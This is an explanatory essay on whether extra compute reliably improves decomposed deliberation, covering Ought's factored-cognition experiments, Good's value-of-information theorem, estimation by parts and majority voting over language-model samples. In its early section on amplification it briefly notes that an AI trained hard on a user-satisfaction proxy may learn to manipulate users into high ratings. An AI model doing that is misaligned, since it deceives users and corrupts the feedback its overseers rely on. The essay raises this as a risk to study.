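# Does more compute make decomposed deliberation reliably better?

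## What is decomposed deliberation, and what would "reliably better" mean?

Decomposed deliberation answers a question by combining the results of many smaller pieces of thinking. The pieces may be sub-questions, repeated attempts at the whole question, single steps of reasoning, or checks on work already done. Audit firms and newsrooms have long worked in a similar way, and AI researchers now study it as a method for machines. Every such process has a budget, meaning the compute or human time it may use on one question. A larger budget sometimes leads to a worse answer, for reasons that can differ depending on how the process uses the extra budget.

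### The 15-minute thought experiment

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, starts with the questions that a person with a computer can answer in 15 minutes. In that time you can look up facts, calculate and weigh considerations, but you probably can't learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Now suppose that during your 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. The next step gives every copy 100 copies of its own, and so on.

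One level of delegation adds 25 hours of thinking. Two levels involve 10,100 copies and about 2,500 hours, and three levels involve more than a million copies and about 250,000 hours, which is over a century of full-time work. Yet no copy works for more than 15 minutes. Factored cognition is the proposal that hard thinking can be done this way, split into small, mostly independent tasks for workers who don't see the whole problem.

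AI safety researchers became interested in decomposed deliberation because training a system requires a signal of how well it is doing, and that signal is hard to get for some tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. For other tasks, neither a program nor a person can provide the signal. For example, nobody can take in enough of a city's transit system, or of the security of a large computer network, to judge the work as a whole. Developers then tend to use a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, and a system trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

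As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues proposed building the training signal from pieces small enough for a person to handle. A person receives a hard question, poses sub-questions, gets sub-answers from several copies of the current AI system and composes an answer from them. Developers train the system to reproduce the answers of the whole group, then repeat the cycle with the improved system. The person only has to work out which sub-questions would help and how the sub-answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that several copies working together can do better than one copy alone. If the group does worse, the system is trained to imitate answers worse than its own.

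Ought also favored small explicit tasks because they leave a record of how people think, and developers can train a model on that record. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a 2022 tutorial with the same title as the project page, contrasts process-based systems, where people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, where they supervise only the final result.

### Ways to spend a larger budget

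In current practice the worker is usually a language model, and the budget is mostly test-time compute, which is compute used while a trained model answers rather than during training. Using it typically leaves no lasting change in the model (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*). Test-time compute is closely linked to factored cognition. Another survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), treats test-time scaling as dividing a task into subtasks. Either human designers or the model itself may choose how to divide the task. Designers of a programming system, for example, might fix the sequence in advance as design, coding, review and testing.

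A small question can illustrate the options. Which months of 2027 contain a Friday the 13th, given that 1 January 2027 is a Friday? The answer is only August. A worker can find it by carrying the weekday forward from month to month. One mistake that is easy to make is treating 2027 as a leap year, which puts every date from March onwards one weekday too late and gives May as the answer.

A process with budget to spare could spend it on any of the following:

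- More attempts. Five workers each answer the whole question separately, and the process returns the most common answer.
- Longer reasoning. One worker keeps going, perhaps redoing the months in a different order to see whether August comes out again.
- Finer steps. One worker states only how many days April has, and another works out only that 30 days move the weekday on by two.
- Deeper recursion. The worker with the question about 13 August asks someone else about 13 July, who asks about 13 June, and so on back to January.
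- More agents. Several workers read one another's notes, so that whoever is building the table of months may hear from a colleague that 2027 is not a leap year.
- More checking. Somebody compares the proposed month, or every line of the working, with a printed calendar.

Fineness and recursion depth are easy to confuse. A manager who directly hands out fifty tiny tasks has divided the work finely, but with a recursion depth of only one. If a large job instead goes down a chain of workers who each pass on half of what they receive, the recursion is deep, but the pieces don't become very small until the end.

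Nearly all of these arrangements have an aggregator and a verifier. The aggregator combines partial results into one answer, whether by counting votes or, as in the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, by having a person read the sub-answers and write a reply. The verifier judges whether an attempt or a step is correct. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. These verifiers are far from equivalent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separates programmatic checks from learned evaluators, which are proxies whose validity depends on how developers trained them and how the process uses them. In the calendar example, checking the May answer against the printed calendar would reveal the error, but a colleague who also believes that 2027 is a leap year would approve the answer.

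Researchers classify the options in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes a single line of reasoning that grows longer, a set of finished candidates, and a search that allocates compute among unfinished ones. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) mainly distinguishes parallel from sequential methods, but also includes hybrid and internal ones. Many practical systems combine methods. For reliability, these labels matter less than the fact that "more compute" can mean different changes. Doubling a budget may mean ten attempts instead of five, or one chain of reasoning twice as long, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

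### Better on average, better on every question, better eventually

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* gives a usable definition of success. It calls a mechanism scalable if its solutions get better as its resources increase. It also raises the worry that adding people might at some point stop making a difference, "or even hurt". To make the problem more precise, Ought treats a worker as a function H that takes in a text and returns a text within 15 minutes, with no memory between calls. It assumes that all workers are well motivated and have the same background knowledge. The whole process is then an algorithm f(x, n), where x is the task and n is the maximum number of calls to H.

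Let q(x, n) be the average quality, over repeated runs, of the answer that f(x, n) returns. "Reliably better" could mean at least three things. Monotone improvement means that the average of q(x, n) over the questions the process will face never falls as n rises. Dominance is stronger and means that q(x, n) never falls as n rises on any question x. Improvement only in the limit means that the process reaches a high standard on each question once n is large enough, though q(x, n) may fall before then.

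Two invented questions are enough to separate average improvement from dominance. The figures are the chances of a correct answer.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 60% | 90% |
| Question B | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 55% | 65% |

The average rises by ten points, but anyone who needed the answer to B is worse off. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If four questions in five behave like B, the same process gives 52% with the small budget and 50% with the large one. (The two budgets tie when three in four do.) Whether improvement is monotone therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the process, and a test on one set may be weak evidence about another. Dominance carries over to any mix of the questions for which it holds. Someone who could recognise B-like questions beforehand would give them the small budget and A-like questions the large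 one, averaging 70% on the original mix, which is higher than either budget achieves alone.

Improvement in the limit is closest to Ought's ambition for factored cognition. Ought considered asking whether there is some simple method f such that, for every task and every rival method, f does at least as well as the rival at some number of calls n. Even if the answer were yes, quality might drop between ten calls and a thousand and recover only at a trillion. Read strictly, the question requires only a single sufficient n, so quality could drop again afterwards. Ought thought it reasonable to expect the answer to be no. A yes would imply that 15-minute workers, suitably organised, could match whatever institutions and tools humanity might ever develop, and could do so without the years of learning that individuals otherwise need.

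Ought also judged that the question was not yet a precise technical one, mainly because assessing quality is itself a hard cognitive task. For complex work, a person can't tell which of two solutions is better just by looking at them. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing on questions with known answers, but such tests leave out the tasks too large for anyone to judge, which are the ones that made decomposition attractive to Christiano and colleagues.

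### Why more should never hurt

There is a short argument that a larger budget cannot do harm. Anyone with 100 calls can make the same 10 calls they would make with a budget of 10, return that answer, and leave the other 90 unused. The best procedure at 100 calls is therefore at least as good as the best at 10. This argument assumes what economists call free disposal, meaning that one can discard a surplus without penalty.

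A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good extends the thought to a surplus that one does use. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor may know only that the champion jockey will ride a certain horse, or may also know many other relevant facts. Each body of evidence gives the horse some probability of winning, and on the view that Ayer was attacking, each probability is correct relative to its evidence. Ayer asked why the bettor should then prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good replied in 1967 that a coherent agent who makes a free observation before acting can never expect to do worse because of it. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954 had published related arguments.

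The proof needs little machinery. An agent must choose one act Aⱼ without knowing which hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and uᵢⱼ is the utility of that act under that hypothesis. An agent who chooses straight away can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

If the agent first makes an observation with possible outcomes Eₖ, the expectation is

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

The two quantities differ in where the maximum is taken. Without the observation, the agent picks one act to cover every outcome. With it, the agent picks the best act for each outcome separately, and the act it would have picked without the observation is still available each time. A sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, so the second quantity can't be smaller than the first. They are equal when the same act is best whatever the observation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that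 may set a different tax regime in each state. It can do at least as well as with one national regime, because it can choose the same regime everywhere.

Ahmed and Salow also use the example of a bet on the racehorse Red Rum, worked through here with made-up odds. You can stake a dollar to win a dollar, and you think the horse has a 60% chance of winning, so your expected gain from betting is 20 cents. A tipster offers a free forecast. Half the time he predicts a win, which would raise your estimate to 80%, and half the time he predicts a loss, which would lower it to 40%. If you listen and bet only when he predicts a win, your expected gain rises to 30 cents. If a less informative tipster's forecasts moved your estimate only to 65% or 55%, you would bet either way, and your expected gain would still be 20 cents.

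Even here, the gain is only in expectation. In a fifth of cases, the tipster predicts a loss, you don't bet your dollar, and Red Rum wins, so you would have done better not to listen. Good's theorem therefore shows that free information improves an ideal reasoner's decisions on average, by the reasoner's own probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that each decision turns out at least as well.

The premises are demanding too. The observation must use up no money, time or opportunities, and making it must not affect the events on which success depends. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that its new confidence in a hypothesis must equal its earlier confidence in that hypothesis given the evidence. It must also know in advance that it will do so. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem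 to imperfect information processing, in which people take a signal at face value, forget things, or believe what they would like to be true.

Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which the agent has none of these faults. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance lets you place the hand only to within one position. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if you win. If the hand points at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. If the hand points at an even number, you buy the odd bet and lose. You can work this out beforehand, and you would do better not to look. The case is controversial because it requires that you can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, but Ahmed and Salow need to show only that Good's conclusion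 is not obviously true.

Both arguments are harder to apply to decomposed deliberation because they depend on the aggregator. Suppose the first worker on the calendar question correctly answers August, and a larger budget adds four more workers, three of whom answer May. Free disposal permits the process to discard those three answers, but the aggregator has to be able to tell that they are the wrong ones. If it only counts votes, it will replace the correct answer with May. Always keeping the first answer would prevent such losses, but the extra budget could then never improve the result. Weighing the new answers is just as hard. If the three workers share one misconception about leap years, their agreement should count roughly as a single opinion, and an aggregator that counts it three times is taking a signal at face value.

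Even with careful weighing, Good's theorem also doesn't cover deliberation, because it is about observations, which bring in new facts. A second pass over the calendar question brings in none, since the starting weekday and the lengths of the months already imply August. Good's ideal agent would see that at once and have no use for a second pass. More thinking can help only workers who fall short of that ideal, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

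## What happened when people worked on problems in small pieces?

People fall well short of Good's ideal reasoner, so extra thinking could help them a lot. Ought used human volunteers, and no machine learning, to test whether it still helps when each person handles only a small piece of the work. Psychologists and forecasting researchers had studied a narrower version of the question since the 1970s by asking people to estimate a number or a probability from its parts.

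### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a short program. One example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. Then a second programmer, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

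The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, a lone programmer could finish 32 problems in 48 hours. This comparison is rough because Ought didn't give the problems to a control group of lone programmers. Each problem also got only about seven turns on average, and 15 of the 40 never had a chain of more than five people, so some relays might have succeeded if they had continued. Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on this kind of problem.

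The longest chain failed despite having more turns, though. Forty-one players made substantial progress on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, but one line of the code handled the first digit of each number wrongly, and nobody had fixed it by the time the last player stopped. Ought thought the program had become too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. On another problem, the players came within 0.00000001 of the correct answer but never got it exactly. The relay worked on a problem called Prize Strings, where players quickly built on what their predecessors had done.

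One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took the full ten minutes, the player said. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

This suggests why it matters whether a relay uses a larger budget for more turns or for longer ones. Suppose that catching up takes eight minutes of every turn. Ten turns of ten minutes then contain 20 minutes of new work. Thirty such turns contain 60 minutes of new work, but ten turns of 30 minutes contain 220 in the same total time. If the notes also grow with every turn, catching up eventually takes the whole ten minutes and further turns add nothing. Some players saw the problem and labelled their notes so that others could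 tell what to skip. They also used some turns just to tidy the document and write down next steps.

Every player in a relay could in principle read everything, so a relay isn't quite what Ought meant by factored cognition. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, a program in which people split a task into a tree of sub-tasks and each person sees only one of them.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

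In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought divided up the work of checking an argument. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a full Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then built the best case for it even if it was false. A second expert picked quotes from the review to undermine that case.

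Ought arranged each case as a claim tree. At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw supporting and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, the expert supported the main claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. Some judges saw one subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and all the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the subclaims were true. The judges never saw the review. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

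At least four people judged each step in the trees that Ought analysed. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and passed the step if that figure was above a chosen threshold. The results below use the best settings Ought could find for each depth.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
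| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Accuracy rises with depth, but the table is weak evidence that depth was responsible. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought also picked the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought did not claim that the two depths really differ. There is stronger support for the idea that the evidence in the trees helped at all, because depths 1 and 2 did better than chance over a range of settings, while judges who had to guess from the claim alone were right about only 20 of 51.

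The choice of aggregator mattered about as much as depth did. At depth 2, the same judgements gave an accuracy of 67% with one choice of percentile and threshold and 55% with another. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. Ought had instead expected occasional mistakes that combining several opinions would smooth out.

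Ought then looked at nine false claims that judges had accepted under a fairly ordinary setting. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the facts that made this clear were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only about 200. Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims correctly reported that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not show this by quoting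 the review.

The rule that every step must pass also makes larger trees more likely to reject true claims. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 20% of the time. A true claim then has an 80% chance of surviving one step but only a 41% chance of surviving four, which is about the average number of steps in Ought's depth-2 trees. A deeper tree gives judges more chances to catch a false claim, but also more chances to reject a true one. It improves on a shallow tree only if splitting the argument makes each step sufficiently easier to judge. In many of Ought's trees, the individual steps were still complicated.

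Ought listed several other limitations. Whoever wrote a claim also wrote its tree, and Ought had told these writers to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some depth-2 judges saw more text than any depth-1 judge, which may have given depth 2 an unfair advantage. Some people judged more than one step of the same tree, and the instructions changed slightly during the study. The claims needed only small inferences from the text, so the results may not apply to harder claims.

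### Estimating a number from its parts

In Ought's experiments, it is hard to tell whether people failed because the work was split or because the task was hard. The older research on judgement usually separates these explanations by having one group answer a question directly and another answer it in parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. One group guessed each quantity outright. The other group estimated components that the researchers had chosen, which were then multiplied together to give the answer. The researchers measured accuracy with the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse if that is larger. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low. These were the average (geometric mean)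 ratios.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
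| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities are all in the millions or billions, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them, in some cases enormously. The first four are all below 5,000, and splitting made the estimates for three of them worse. Some of these differences could be chance, since only the results for the coin, the immigrants, the area, the accidents and the wheat were statistically significant individually. But MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 study. For six very large quantities on which people disagreed a lot, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five smaller ones on which people mostly agreed, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

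This pattern makes sense because errors multiply. If three components are each off by a factor of 2, their product is off by at most a factor of 8, and usually by less, because some errors cancel. That is a big improvement for someone whose direct guess would be off by a factor of 30. But if people already know a quantity to within a factor of 1.2, like the number of presidents, multiplying three components that are each off by a factor of 1.2 can give an answer that is off by a factor of 1.7. So splitting helps when people know the parts much better than the whole, and when their estimates of the parts aren't all too high or all too low.

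MacGregor and Armstrong also stress the second condition. If you overestimate two components by 20% each, the product is 44% too high. The immigration question met neither condition, because people disagreed about each component as much as about the total, and their errors on the components were not independent. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise warns that multiplying components is especially sensitive to correlated errors, mistakes that several estimates tend to share.

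To decide beforehand which questions to split, MacGregor and Armstrong suggest checking how uncertain people are, for example by seeing how much their direct guesses differ, and splitting only when the answer is both uncertain and likely to be very large. In their experiment, using the highest quarter of direct guesses would have correctly sorted all ten quantities into large and small, so a process could leave the smaller ones whole. The rule would have wrongly split the *TV Guide* question, but the loss there was small.

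There is less evidence on forecasts. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with a control group's forecasts of the whole. The review did find some successes. In 1990, for example, Edmundson found that people extrapolated a series of figures more accurately when they judged its trend, seasonal swings and random variation separately than when they forecast in one go. The review also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out.

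People who split a question also tend to think about it for longer, which complicates even the positive results. MacGregor and Armstrong gave the decomposition group only half as many problems as the other group because time was short. A direct guess made with equal effort might therefore have done just as well. Extra effort does not easily explain the immigration result, where people did more work and got a much worse answer.

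### Splitting a hypothesis changes how likely it seems

When people estimate a probability, splitting the problem can shift their estimate in a predictable direction. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault trees* (1978), using diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group saw a version with three of the main branches missing.

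People who saw an incomplete diagram should have counted the missing cases under "all other problems", but they were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. Adding more detail to the diagram had only small effects. But when the researchers split one branch into two, people judged that part of the diagram more important, although it covered the same faults.

Tversky and Koehler gave a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that an event usually seems more likely when it is described in more detail. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same. They also give a hypothesis a lower probability when someone spells out its alternatives.

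The effect appears even when people have no list to take as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have that many children. The digit gave no hint about the answer, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect either. Researchers later asked 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people to judge how likely it was that a lost person had left the search area. They gave a higher probability if they had first gone through five ways it could have happened.

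In decomposed deliberation, the error can grow with the number of pieces. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 40% chance that a building project will finish late. If she instead asks five colleagues about five separate causes of delay, and each estimate is three points too high, the estimates add up to 55%. With ten causes, they add up to 70%. (The figures are invented and assume that no two causes occur together.) The total rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the project, because the errors all point the same way and don't cancel out.

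The opposite can happen when an event requires several things to go right. A forecaster may break it into stages, estimate the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the estimates. Eight stages at 80% each give 17%, while eight at 90% give 43%, so being slightly too cautious at each stage makes the total much too low. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* mentions critics who think this method reliably makes events look less likely than they are. Splitting an event into alternative causes and splitting it into required stages may therefore bias the answer in opposite directions, and a person who sees only one piece cannot notice either bias.

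Still, people can improve a probability estimate by working from parts. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They estimated some probabilities directly. For others, they gave probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers combined mathematically. In two experiments, the combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students took the same questionnaire again.

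### The argument from real organisations

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that we don't need small experiments to see that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work, because companies and bureaucracies already provide far more evidence. He was criticizing proposals like Ought's, whose endless tree of assistants he called an infinite bureaucracy. He presented the piece as a deliberately one-sided rant, not as his considered view.

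Wentworth thinks most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and that their organisations still work badly because coordination is scarce. His example is a lawyer and a business owner who write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both want a good contract. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows the law to write a much better one. He says he has seen the same thing with product designers who can program. He also points out that companies would profit greatly from a general solution to coordination problems but haven't found one.

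Wentworth argues that large companies can do things no individual could without showing that factored cognition works. A hundred people can match any one person simply by letting one of them do the whole job, which is the free-disposal argument again. Factored cognition requires a hundred people to succeed when none of them does more than a small part. He also thinks that an assembly line proves too little, because the method fails on any project with even one essential problem that people can't split without missing something important. An engineer in the same discussion added that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would make no progress.

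Wentworth also relied on the relay experiment, which he knew about from a participant. He said that players had about five minutes each (he wasn't sure of the figure), the shared document was mostly useless, and progress mostly didn't build up. Eventually, he said, one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem alone. Ought's write-up only partly matches this account, though Wentworth thought it basically did. Ought reports few solutions, messy notes and a stubborn bug, but it also says that turns lasted ten minutes and that players on Prize Strings built on one another's work. It doesn't mention a lone solver. If there was one, some of the four successes didn't come from splitting up the problem.

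Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that firms are a poor analogy for a tree of AI workers. Real employees have different interests, and economic theories of why firms exist and where they waste effort depend on that fact. Employees are also expensive, so firms can't hire as many coordinators as they could use, while a tree of cheap copies could. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules because nobody knew how much a given activity was worth to somebody else. This continued until they put a price on each person's risk of infection.

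Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Dai and added that identical workers would have less office politics. He also argued that copies make it much cheaper to develop good working methods. Training a thousand employees in an elaborate procedure costs about a thousand times as much as training one, but developers who use the same AI model for every role only have to work out the procedure once. Wentworth accepted this point and said researchers should therefore make testing such procedures on people a high priority. Shah's argument also fits the relay results, since Ought's players had to invent their system of notes as they went along. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would be close to hopeless for one of the harder problems. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

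I think the replies weaken Wentworth's conclusion more than his examples.

### How far the results reach

The replies don't address the case of the lawyer and the business owner, who already want the same thing and still struggle to share what they know. Copies could make it more practical to work around such difficulties, but none of the studies with people used nearly enough working time to test that. The longest relay chain amounted to less than seven hours of work, and Ought's claim trees had about four steps on average. Two levels of delegation in Ought's thought experiment would take about 2,500 hours.

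The studies also differ in whether participants had to work out how to split the problem. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the components, so their participants skipped the step that Wentworth thinks people do badly. The relay players did have to split the problem, but they had little practice and no agreed method. Better-prepared workers might have done much better, though a larger problem might have been much harder to split.

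Dominance requires that extra work does no harm on any question, so even a small study can refute it with one clear exception. The immigration estimate is a good candidate. When people put more work into it, their typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Adding more people who estimated the same components with the same bias wouldn't have fixed this. Extra work could still improve answers on average despite a few exceptions like this one.

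In his most ambitious argument, Shah said that if each worker can ask two sub-questions and developers repeat the cycle of amplification and training 100 times, the final system approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human institution has ever tried. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group does at least slightly better than an individual, a medium-sized group does better than a small one, and so on. He was fairly confident about the first comparison, because small teams in the real world often beat individuals. Ought made an early attempt at one of the later comparisons by testing depth 1 against depth 2, which produced 33 and 34 correct verdicts respectively.

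## Does asking more times and taking a vote help?

The simplest way to make a group bigger is to give every worker the whole question and return the most common answer. Nobody has to split the problem or leave notes for a successor, and the aggregator only has to check whether answers match. The workers can even be copies of one language model if it picks its words partly at random, because its reasoning then varies somewhat from run to run.

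Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method under the name self-consistency. Their prompt first shows the model a few questions with written-out solutions, so that it will reason in words before answering. The model then answers the new question many times, sampling its words instead of always taking the likeliest one. Finally, a program discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to end at the same answer however much they differed along the way, and mistaken ones to scatter. (A vote can also settle each small step of a longer task, or follow a discussion among the voters.)

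Taking a vote over 40 samples per question produced large gains for some 2022 models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Google's PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM also gained less on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, where it rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. No model's average score fell on any of the main benchmarks, but the averages could hide losses on individual questions.

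### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Kohli describes the theorem in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), if voters are independent and each is better than chance, their majority becomes more accurate as their number grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

Suppose there are two possible answers and an odd number n of independent voters, each of whom is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

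P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is 0.6, three voters are right 65% of the time, five are right 68% of the time and 101 are right 98% of the time. If p is 0.4, the same formula gives 35%, 32% and 2%.

Two extra voters can change the result only if the existing vote has a margin of one and both newcomers side with the minority. Writing m for (n + 1)/2, the effect of adding them is

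P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative. So when there are two possible answers, each extra pair of votes helps on questions where p is above one half and hurts where it is below. Voting achieves dominance only if the worker is right at least half the time on every question.

When there are many possible answers, the correct one will win a large enough vote if it is more likely than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If a worker is right 34% of the time, the correct answer will win when the other 66% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, but lose when one wrong answer takes 56%. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of votes needed grows as one over the square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, so a gap of one percentage point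 takes about a hundred times as many votes as a gap of ten.

When a question has many possible answers, accuracy can even rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a worker gives the correct answer 35% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and a different stray answer each remaining time. One vote is right 35% of the time. Three votes, with ties broken at random, are right about 37% of the time, because the stray answers rarely win. With enough votes, however, the common wrong answer almost always wins.

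### Why the average can rise and then fall

Now suppose each question on a benchmark has two possible answers. For half of the questions, the worker has a 0.9 probability of answering each one correctly. For the other half, the probability is 0.45.

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.425 | 0.699 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.407 | 0.699 |
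| 7 | 0.997 | 0.392 | 0.694 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Voting can raise accuracy on the easier half by at most 0.1, and most of that gain comes from the first few votes. Accuracy on the harder half falls more slowly, but it can fall by as much as 0.45. With 101 votes, overall accuracy is about 0.58, well below the accuracy of a single vote. A researcher who tested only one, three and five votes would miss this decline.

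Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real data in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. They tested two systems using GPT-3.5. Vote picks the most common answer. Filter-Vote first asks the model to review each of its answers, then counts only the ones it approves, or all of them if it approves none. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check, the accuracy of both systems rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. On high-school physics questions from the MMLU benchmark, Vote's accuracy followed the same pattern, but Filter-Vote's fell and then rose.

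Chen and colleagues' explanation is the one in the worked example. They call a question easy if a vote over unlimited calls would get it right and difficult if it would not. In slides about the work, they classify 53% of the physics questions as easy for Vote and 47% as difficult. More calls improved accuracy on the easy questions and reduced it on the difficult ones.

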